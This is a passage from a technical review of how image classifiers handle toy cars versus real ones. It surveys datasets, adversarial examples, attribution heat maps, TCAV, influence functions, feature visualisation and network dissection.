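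Wang and colleagues took Inception-v3, already trained on ImageNet, and retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into scores for labels. They used 1,100 Toybox images per category, then tested the network on 100 ImageNet photographs per category. When the training images showed only one object per category, the network got 60.6% of the photographs wrong, compared with 91.7% for random guessing. The error fell to 52.0% with two objects and 21.4% with thirty, although the number of training images stayed the same. Extra views of the same objects helped less. With twelve objects per category, the error fell from 33.0% with one image of each object to 24.8% with forty.

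A last layer trained on toy animals and vehicles worked on ImageNet, so the features the network computes for toys evidently overlap with those it learned from photographs of real things. But the reported errors are averages over all 12 categories, four of which contain no toys, so they do not measure how well the network did on cars. The last layer was also trained on toys and tested on real things, and success in that direction does not guarantee success in the other. Wang and colleagues filmed every object indoors against an off-white wall. Their videos contain no roads, so a last layer trained on them is unlikely to depend on roads, and it can recognise a car on a road by its wheels and windows. A last layer trained on photographs of real cars could put a large weight on the road, as Model A does, and then fail on the toy.

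Two later experiments with Toybox do not fill this gap. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) tested an ImageNet-trained network on the toys, but only after training a new last layer on Toybox images. *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues, 2023) trained a network from scratch on 27 objects per category, and the network correctly labelled 73.6% of images of the remaining three. It made these errors even though it was trained on Toybox objects, so errors on toys need not come from the difference between toys and real things.

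Orhan and colleagues also ran a test relevant to Model A. Using video from a camera on a child's head, they tested whether networks could distinguish images labelled "car" from images labelled "road", although many of the images contained both. The network trained on ImageNet and one trained on the child's video both achieved relatively high accuracy. Networks can therefore compute features that separate a car from the road under it. Whether a given classifier relies on those features depends on whether its training labels required it to tell the two apart.

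### The toy turtle labelled a rifle

Scientific American's *When AI Steers Us Astray* reported the best-known mistake with a toy, in which researchers fooled an AI program "into identifying a plastic toy turtle as a rifle". The article asked what would happen if a robot soldier did the same, but did not mention that the researchers had designed the turtle's surface to cause this error.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the turtle with a 3D printer. They had white-box access to Inception-v3, so they could calculate how each small change to the colours on the shell would alter the score for "rifle", a label they had picked at random. A pattern that works in one photograph usually fails when the camera moves. They therefore looked for a pattern x′ that maximised an average over many simulated photographs t, which varied the angle, distance,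 lighting and camera noise:

average over t of [ log P("rifle" | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the turtle's original colouring. The first term rewards a high probability for "rifle", the second penalises visible differences from the original, and λ sets the balance between them. In 100 real photographs of the finished turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and labelled 2 correctly as a turtle. A baseball designed to be misclassified as an espresso was labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

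This is unlikely to happen with a toy from a shop, because nobody chose its paint job by searching for the pattern that most misleads a particular network. Athalye and colleagues also printed a turtle and a baseball with their original colouring, and Inception-v3 labelled them correctly in every photograph. The plain turtle is one of the few direct tests of whether a classifier trained on photographs recognises a physical model of a living thing. However, it is only one turtle, and Athalye and colleagues counted any of ImageNet's five turtle labels as correct.

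They also used computer models of ten objects, including a car and a taxi. The classifier correctly labelled the objects in their original colouring in 68.8% of randomly chosen poses. The standard deviation was 31.2 points, so accuracy was far higher for some objects than for others. The average does not show how accurately the classifier labelled the car or the taxi.

### Objects that look like something else

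A toy car looks like a car but is arguably a different kind of thing. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) studied this conflict with animals in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*. They collected nine sets of three images. Each set showed an animal, an ordinary object and an object made to look like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. They then compared how VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two networks trained on ImageNet, responded to the 27 images.

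Bracci and colleagues measured how much the networks' final scores differed between each pair of images, then compared the results with two possible groupings. One puts the cow mug with the ordinary mug because neither is alive, and the other puts it with the cow because they look alike. The first grouping had a correlation of 0.73 with VGG-19's responses and 0.55 with GoogLeNet's, while the second had correlations close to zero (−0.04 and −0.01). People asked to arrange the pictures by similarity used both groupings but favoured the first (0.66 against 0.41). Activity in the part of their brains that responds to objects fitted the second grouping better.

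Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from people's scalps and found that the brain's early response to such look-alikes closely resembles its response to real animals. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, investigated why networks behave differently, using 99 images of animals, ordinary objects and animal-shaped objects, including cuddly toys. AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet, again grouped the look-alikes with objects (0.60 against 0.07). The grouping reversed when Duyck and colleagues retrained the last two layers to put look-alikes and animals in the same class (0.16 against 0.57). Other changes, including training networks to favour shape over texture, did not reverse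 it. Reliance on texture is therefore probably not the whole reason networks group the cow mug with other mugs.

These experiments show that a general resemblance does not always decide how a network responds, but they provide little evidence about toy cars. A cow mug still has a handle, and ImageNet has a label for mugs, so the network has learned features that fit what the object really is. A toy car has the same visible parts as a real one, and ImageNet has no label for toy cars. Both are also inanimate, so a network can't separate them by distinguishing animals from objects. Duyck and colleagues' retraining is more useful here, because it shows that a developer can choose how the network groups look-alikes by including them in the training data.

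### Renditions and current models

ImageNet-R comes closer to a test on toys, since its renditions include them. ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of its images, against 7.9% of ordinary photographs, so a classifier with a good test score can do badly on likenesses. But the 63.9% figure combines toys with tattoos, embroidery and line drawings. *Beyond calibration* (2022) divided the images into 15 types of rendition, including toys, and used them to study how closely networks' confidence matches their accuracy, but it does not report how often networks classified the toys correctly.

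More training data did not always help much. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the standard ImageNet training set, reduced the error on ImageNet-R by about one point. A larger network pretrained on roughly a billion Instagram images reduced it to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet excluded. The improvement may therefore come from having trained on toys and drawings rather than from a better ability to generalise from photographs.

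The best recent models probably benefit from the same thing. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from Meta that learn from billions of captioned images. Such a model can classify an image without training on ImageNet's labels by finding the label whose text best matches the image. The table compares ResNet-50 with one of these models, MoE-ViE-L/16. The ResNet-50 figures come from D'Amour and colleagues for the first two rows and from Hendrycks and colleagues for the others.

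| Percentage correct | ResNet-50 | MoE-ViE-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| ObjectNet (varied settings and positions) | 25.9 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 36.1 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected because ResNet-50 failed on them) | 2.2 | 75.4 |

The newer model is less than five points ahead on ImageNet but more than fifty points ahead on each of the other collections, so comparing only their ImageNet scores would miss nearly all of the difference. ImageNet-R has only 200 labels to choose from, while ImageNet has 1,000, so the newer model's 91.5% on renditions does not mean that it recognises them more easily than photographs.

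Hendrycks, Zhao and their colleagues designed ImageNet-A to be difficult. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet labels and discarded all those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (11%) remained after this filter, and they chose 80 that were clear to a human eye. The full collection has 7,500 images. ResNet-50's accuracy of 2.2% is low because of the filter, so it does not measure how common such failures are. DenseNet-121's result is more informative because that network played no part in the selection. It also got only about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal photographs with those labels. People got about 90% of the selected images right. Networks with different designs and good scores had many of the same weaknesses, and their test sets contained too few difficult photographs to reveal them.

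Direct tests of recent models on toy cars are scarce. None of the benchmarks discussed here gives a separate figure for how often a classifier trained on real cars labels a toy car as "car". *MEBench* (2025), a test of models that process both images and text, uses 3D models of toy-like objects, including cars. But it treats the toy-like car as an ordinary, familiar "car" and tests whether models apply an invented word to an unfamiliar object nearby.

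The scores on ImageNet-R do suggest which error to expect. ResNet-50 often failed to recognise a likeness, so it might well have missed a toy jeep that the curators of a toy museum wanted to find. A model that correctly labels 91.5% of the renditions will probably call most toy jeeps "jeep". This would help the museum, but a driving system built on the same model would be more likely to brake for a toy. ImageNet-R cannot show whether the model could tell a toy jeep from a real one, because it has no "toy jeep" label. A developer using a model that matches images with text could add that label and check whether the model chooses it.

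## Heat maps and concept scores: checking a failure already suspected

If a developer photographs a toy car on a play mat and the classifier labels it "car", the classifier may be responding only to the toy's wheels and windows, as Model B did, or partly to the printed road, as Model A did. Several widely used methods are meant to show which. They mark the parts of the photograph that raised the score, measure how the score responds to a concept such as "road surface", or list the training photographs that contributed most to the score. Each method requires a suitable photograph or concept, which someone who already suspects a problem with toys can provide.

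### Drawing a heat map

The simplest attribution map uses gradients. Write h(x) for the logit for "car" when the network receives image x. The map shows the size of the logit's gradient at each pixel value x_j:

gradient map at j = | ∂h(x) / ∂x_j |

The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. These maps tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their maps.

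For a linear model, the gradient is a complete explanation. Model A's gradients are its weights of 3, 2 and 4 on wheels, windows and road, whatever the photograph shows. In a deep network, the gradient varies between photographs and can mislead. Once a wheel detector is responding fully, a slightly clearer wheel adds nothing to the score, so the gradient at the wheel can be close to zero even if the network would not classify the photograph as a car without the wheel.

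*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with this. The method starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the photograph. It adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_j(x) = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂h(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_j ] dα

The values for all the pixels add up to h(x) − h(x′), the photograph's score minus the baseline's. This property is called completeness. If the baseline for Model A is a photograph with none of the three features, a car on a road gets 3 for wheels, 2 for windows and 4 for road. These add up to 9, the difference between the car photograph's logit of 3 and the baseline's logit of −6.

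For a toy car on a carpet, the same calculation gives 3, 2 and 0. The road gets zero because it is absent from both the photograph and the baseline, even though Model A answers "not a car" because the road is missing. Similarly, with a black baseline, x_j − x′_j is zero for a black pixel, so a black tyre gets almost no credit however much the network relies on it.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works with the network's channels instead of its pixels. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j), usually in the last convolutional layer. The method first gives each channel a weight, which is the average gradient of the logit over all positions in that channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

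w_k = average over (i, j) of ∂h / ∂A_k(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

Suppose a wheel channel has a weight of 0.5 and a carpet channel has a weight of −0.2. Where their values are 6 and 1, the map shows 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. On bare carpet, where their values are 0 and 5, the total is −1, which the map shows as 0. A carpet that lowers the score for "car" therefore looks the same on the map as one that has no effect. The map is also coarse, because ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 positions, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

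*Grad-CAM* reports tests in which untrained people used a sharpened version of these maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answers. The maps therefore contain some information that the answers do not. But recognising the better of two networks is easier than predicting what a single network will get wrong.

### Scoring a concept

A heat map shows where something in a photograph affected the score, and the viewer has to guess what it was. A bright patch under a car might mean that the network responds to tarmac, to shadow or to the bottom of the tyres. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed naming the concept first and then measuring its effect on a label. They called the method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether "road surface" affects the label "car", an inspector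 would do the following:

1. Collect photographs of road surfaces, preferably without cars, and a second set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 examples of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the values of all the units in one layer. Write f(x) for this list of values.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the road surfaces, is the concept activation vector.
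4. Take a photograph of a car and calculate how the logit for "car" would change if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction. This is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where h now gives the logit as a function of the layer's values.
5. Repeat step 4 for every car photograph. The TCAV score is the fraction for which S(x) is above zero.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard the concept if the scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

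In a layer with only two units, v might be (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one photograph might be (0.5, −0.2). Then S(x) = 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28, so a little more "road surface" would raise the score for "car". If S(x) is positive for 170 of 200 car photographs, the TCAV score is 0.85.

The significance test is necessary because any set of pictures produces a vector, even if that vector is meaningless. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" seemed to matter for classifying zebras until the test removed it. Among the concepts that passed, "red" mattered for fire engines and "arms" for dumbbells.

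The score measures how often the effect is positive and ignores its size. Model A's weight on the road is 4, so its TCAV score for "road surface" would be 1. A model that fits the same training photographs with a weight of 0.1 on the road would also score 1, even though it would classify a toy on a carpet as a car and Model A would not. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes size.

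TCAV's developers also tested it on networks whose reliance on captions they could check separately. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the set in which different proportions of the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which could still classify them. For cabs, all four networks had relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores agreed.

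Fifty people tried to reach the same conclusions from heat maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their confidence was very high about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Ranking training photographs

Influence functions estimate how much the loss on one test photograph would change if a given training photograph counted slightly more in training, without retraining the network. For a test photograph t and a training photograph i, the estimate is −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. An inspector who submits a photograph of a toy car gets back a list of training photographs ranked by estimated influence. If the top of the list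 is full of cars on roads, the road may explain the network's answer, and if it contains toys labelled "car", the training labels may explain it. The estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, and a person still has to notice what the listed photographs have in common.

### Planted faults and 200 participants

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds of method on planted faults. They used knee X-rays, photographs of ten dog breeds, and hand X-rays that the model had to sort into five age groups. In each case they added an artificial signal (a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty.

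To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted it as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for every signal and class. They then compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity that gives 1 for identical images. Three comparisons matter here:

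- **Known signal:** how closely a faulty model's map, for an image with the signal, matches an ideal map that marks only the signal. High is good.
- **Cause for concern:** how closely a faulty model's map matches a normal model's map for an image without the signal. High is bad, because nothing would alert the inspector.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two models' maps match for an image with the signal. High is bad, because the normal model then looks faulty too.

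The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| Comparison | Tag, gradient map | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient map | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
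| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave similar results to the plain gradient map. All four methods could mark a tag in the image, but not the blur. They also tended to mark the tag even when the model did not use it. A heat map that highlights the hand holding a toy car is therefore weak evidence that the hand affected the label.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the faulty models' maps looked different from the normal models', even without the signal. They still conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown fault. This seems right for an inspector who has only one model, because they have no normal version to compare it with, and a difference would not show what is wrong even if they did.

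TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts, but it had limited success with the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so nobody has to think of concepts to test. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. Influence rankings brought up training images with the signal if the test image had it too.

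Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw the model's predictions, with or without one kind of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using the model. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

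| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV conclusively rejected the faulty models. The explanations helped the unwarned groups somewhat. Their median rating for faulty models was 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the influence group also gave the normal models a 3, so someone deciding whether to use the model would have learned little from these ratings.

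### Letting a computer read the explanations

People might be bad at reading heat maps. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by using a second classifier, instead of people, to detect faulty models from their explanations. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then classified the remaining models as faulty or normal. A score of 0.5 means that it did no better than guessing.

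They also objected to the earlier similarity measures. When they replaced the heat maps with random noise, the cause-for-concern measure gave 0.996, slightly higher than the 0.991 for ideal heat maps, so it did not show that the noise was worthless. Their own measure gave the noise 0.512.

The second classifier did well with real explanations. On images of simple 3D shapes, it scored 0.987 to 1.00 with integrated gradients. On flat shapes, it scored 0.717 to 0.831 with heat maps and 0.795 to 0.887 with influence rankings. It often succeeded on images that lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class, even though people could see nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

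This answers part of the objection, because the explanations contain more information about a fault than people can see, even when the signal is absent from the image. But the second classifier learned to recognise each fault from 70 models deliberately given it, so somebody had to think of the fault first. To look for reliance on roads this way, a developer would have to train many car classifiers that rely on roads and many that do not. The result would be more relevant to unsuspected failures if a classifier trained on the square could also recognise models with the stripe. Photographs of cars are also much more varied than the simple shapes in these tests.

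In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) use Grad-CAM or a similar method to find the important regions of a photograph, then black out the rest. Instead of training a special reader, they give the result to a general model that handles images and text, which scores from 0 to 5 how well the visible part supports the predicted label. A photograph labelled "car" in which only tarmac remains should score low, even if the label is right. The program can do this for thousands of photographs and count how often a correct label came with the wrong region.

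On 200 photographs, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.54 with the average human score, while the human scorers correlated with each other at 0.71. The researchers accepted 85.58% of its written explanations. They then trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs, some on cat pictures with a red dot in the corner, and counted each model's wrong labels and low scores on 20 images. Models trained with the dot tended to have higher counts, and the correlation between count and type of training had an absolute value of 0.70.

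Using a model such as GPT-4o-mini to read heat maps is useful for a developer who has too many to look through, and newer models would probably read them better. It could also flag a shortcut that nobody had named, as long as the shortcut occupies its own part of the picture. Better reading would not help where the heat map itself is wrong, as it was for the blurred backgrounds.

### Why a map of one photograph says little about another

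*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, a heat map is an unreliable guide to how a classifier's score would change if the image changed. An inspector might use a heat map of a real car this way to predict what the classifier will do with a toy car. If the wheels got a high positive value, for instance, the inspector might presume that bigger wheels would raise the score.

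A small example shows the problem. Two models each compute a logit for "car" that depends only on the ratio of wheel height to car height, and they classify an image as a car when the logit is above zero.

| Wheel height | Model C's logit | Model D's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.4 (real car) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 (toy car) | 2.5 | −2 |

The logits follow straight lines between these points. With one feature, completeness allows only one attribution, the logit for the photograph minus the logit for the baseline. For the real car this is 2 − 0 = 2 in both models, even though Model C classifies the toy with large wheels as a car and Model D does not. The plain gradient at 0.4 distinguishes the models, with a value of 5 for Model C and −40 for Model D. However, it describes only small changes, and a toy can differ from a car by a lot.

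The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another common method. Linear here means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method treats each feature as if it were on its own. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary within some range around its value in the photograph, and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

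Suppose an inspector wants to distinguish models that respond to a change in one way from models that respond in another. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models of the second kind, that the inspector recognises one correctly. Specificity is the same for models of the first kind. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The original claims that integrated gradients was unique had met with counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of mathematical requirements that only integrated gradients satisfies. The theorem still applies to integrated gradients, even though no other method meets those requirements.

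The theorem covers the worst case, and training might never produce a network like Model D. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three standard collections of small images. They used heat maps to predict how the output would respond when they changed one pixel by up to a tenth of its range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, SmoothGrad and plain gradients all did about as well as guessing. Single pixels are a hard test, and a map might be more reliable about a whole wheel. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) partly supports this. It proves that scoring features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that scoring them as a group can work. Wheels and windows, which nearly always appear together on cars, could form such a group.

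Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times on changed inputs. They calculate that, if a model's output cannot change too abruptly, around 20,000 runs are enough to test whether it responds to any of ten pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. For the toy with large wheels, this means editing the wheels in the photograph and reading the new score.

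### Car photographs labelled as cassette players

Inspection has also found a mistake with cars that nobody seems to have been looking for. In *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022), Liu, Dey and Gleich developed a method that draws a map of a whole collection of images instead of explaining them one by one. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet labels, including "cassette player", "gas pump" and "garbage truck". Their program linked each image to the five that produced the most similar activity inside the network. It then split the collection into small overlapping groups with similar predictions, drew each group as a point and connected groups that shared an image.

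Martialay explains in *The mind's eye of a neural network system* that dots of one colour appear among dots of another on the map where the network cannot separate two labels. Liu and colleagues found a few images labelled "cassette player" in the "gas pump" part of the map, and seven of them were photographs of cars. They suspect the pictures came from sales listings that mentioned a cassette player.

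A list of the model's errors would not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues trained the model 100 times, and on average only 1.3 of the seven images counted as errors. For the others, the model's label, "cassette player", matched the incorrect label in the dataset. In all 100 maps, at least four of the seven appeared close together among images from another class, and in 74 maps all seven did. The program took about one minute to process the collection, compared with almost four hours for influence functions, which also found confusing images.

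This is a success, and the inspectors did not need to suspect anything about cassette players beforehand. But they found wrong labels in the data; they did not predict how the model would treat a new kind of object. They also already had the seven photographs in their collection. A map of ImageNet could reveal toys labelled "sports car", but a map of a collection without toys would not show any.

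### With toy photographs and without them

A developer who has photographs of toy cars can use these methods to look for the reasons behind the model's labels. If Grad-CAM highlights the printed road on the play mat, the developer can cover the road and see whether the label's score falls. The developer can also use TCAV to test concepts such as "carpet", "hand" or "shiny plastic", calculating the TCAV score over the toy photographs instead of photographs of real cars. An influence ranking may show that the training set contains toys. Each result suggests a prediction about other toys, which the developer should check with a few more photographs because the heat maps in these experiments were often misleading.

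Without toy photographs, the developer can still test some suspicions. If "road surface" has a high TCAV score on ordinary car photographs, the model may misclassify cars that are not on a road, including a toy on a carpet. The developer would then have to test such images directly, since the score does not show whether the effect is large enough to change the label.

Size would be harder to investigate because it isn't located in one part of the picture, so a heat map of a real car can't highlight it. In this way it is more like the blurred background than the hospital tag. A developer could try to define "small object seen from close up" as a concept, but only after realising that someone might show the model a toy.

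## Reading the features inside the network

A developer who has no toy photographs could predict how the network would label a toy if they knew which features it combines to produce a high score for "car" and could work out which of those features the toy shares. Researchers have tried to identify a network's features by generating images that activate a unit, comparing units with labelled objects, and following the weights from one layer to the next. More recently, they have trained a second network to separate features that share the same units.

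### Images that excite a unit

Feature visualisation creates an image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. The program starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel should change to raise the response, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. For a whole channel k, it looks for the image x that maximises

average over (i, j) of A_k(i, j) − penalty(x)

where A_k(i, j) is the channel's value at position (i, j), as it was for Grad-CAM. The program can also maximise the logit for a label. A developer could therefore see what most raises the score for "sports car" without having a photograph of any car, real or toy.

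Without the penalty, the program finds dense, meaningless patterns that excite the unit but never occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which applied the method to GoogLeNet, relates them to adversarial patterns like the one on the turtle's shell. It describes three kinds of remedy. The program can penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that fragile patterns do not survive. Or it can use another model that has learned what real photographs look like. This last option gives the most realistic images, but a viewer cannot tell whether a wheel came from the classifier or the other model.

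Optimisation's main advantage over looking through photographs is that it can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside it. A unit for wheels and a unit for the tarmac under them would respond to many of the same car photographs. An optimised image should contain only what raises the response, so it could show whether a network relies on the road.

A single generated image can still be misleading. The image for one of GoogLeNet's channels had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the program produced several different images for the channel, some had no eyes, and the channel turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. If the developer in the same way mistakes a channel that responds to dark circles for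 one that responds to wheels, they will make wrong predictions about toys.

People also learn less from these optimised images than from ordinary photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), participants saw images that strongly excite a channel of InceptionV1, then picked which of two new photographs excited it more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% after seeing ordinary photographs, when guessing would give 50%. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a similar test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 130,000 answers. Units in the newer, more accurate networks were no easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet.

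Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Don't trust your eyes*. They modified networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary images while the networks' behaviour on photographs stayed practically the same. In simplified form, suppose that s is 1 for an optimised image and 0 for a photograph, and that a unit computes

(1 − s) · wheels + s · stripes

A car classifier can be deliberately built so that a unit's visualisation shows stripes, although the unit detects wheels in every photograph. Geirhos and colleagues also found that even an unmodified InceptionV1 processes optimised images differently from photographs in many of its layers. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explaining AI, adds that researchers don't fix the visualisation procedure in advance, but adjust it after judging the images it produces. A clear picture of a wheel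 may therefore partly reflect what the researchers hoped to see, so it is best treated as a hypothesis about the unit and tested with photographs.

### Matching units with labelled objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's judgement with a measurement. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, their program finds a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It then compares the region M where the unit exceeds the threshold with the region L that people marked for a concept:

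IoU = (total area where M and L overlap) / (total area covered by M or L)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that value is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. One set of results from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and colleagues worked, lists a "wheel" unit and a "road" unit that each score 0.05. If the wheel unit's region and the marked wheels have equal areas, a score of 0.05 means that less than 10% of each overlaps the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. It also objects that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit to detect that concept.

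A unit can have a low IoU with an object and still be a good sign that the object is there. It might, for example, respond to the tail of an aeroplane and miss most of the aeroplane's area. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, such as "runway" and "ski resort". One of its units had an IoU of only 0.09 with aeroplanes, but a simple threshold on that unit distinguished ImageNet's aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. In the 2017 work, human raters judged labels for units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one network. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people.

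To answer the second objection, the 2020 study set units to zero and measured what the network could no longer do. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes with units set to zero.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing gives 50%) |
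|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units reduced accuracy over all 365 labels only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the damage was specific to one label. The other labels followed the same pattern, and accuracy on each fell to 53.0% on average when the researchers removed its 20 most important units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%.

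A developer could use the same procedure on a car classifier without using any toys. If setting a "road" unit to zero made the network miss many real cars, the developer could predict a lower score for a toy on a carpet. The prediction would be rough, because removing a unit is a larger change than removing the road from one picture. The method also depends on the list of concepts, since, as Bau and colleagues point out, a unit that detects something nobody has marked in the images will score badly. For example, if the network relied on the gap between a car's body and the ground, the unit that detected this gap would look uninterpretable unless someone had marked such gaps.

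### How InceptionV1 detects a car

An inspector who knows what the units in one layer detect can see from the weights how the next layer combines them, without needing a list of concepts. Olah and colleagues call a group of connected features a circuit.

*Zoom In* describes a car detector in mixed4c, a layer a little over halfway through InceptionV1. It takes its main inputs from units in the previous layer that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Each input has its own small grid of weights. The window weights are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and the wheel weights are the reverse. Car bodies raise the response, especially near the bottom. The detector therefore responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and an inspector can see this in the weights without showing the network a picture.

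The numbers in this example are invented, but they have the same signs as the real weights. A window adds 2 at the top and subtracts 1 at the bottom, a wheel adds 2 at the bottom and subtracts 1 at the top, and a car body adds 1 anywhere. A negative total becomes zero, as in the rest of the network.

| Object | Windows | Wheels | Body | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
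| Toy with painted windows, if the window unit responds to paint | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Toy with painted windows, if it does not | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
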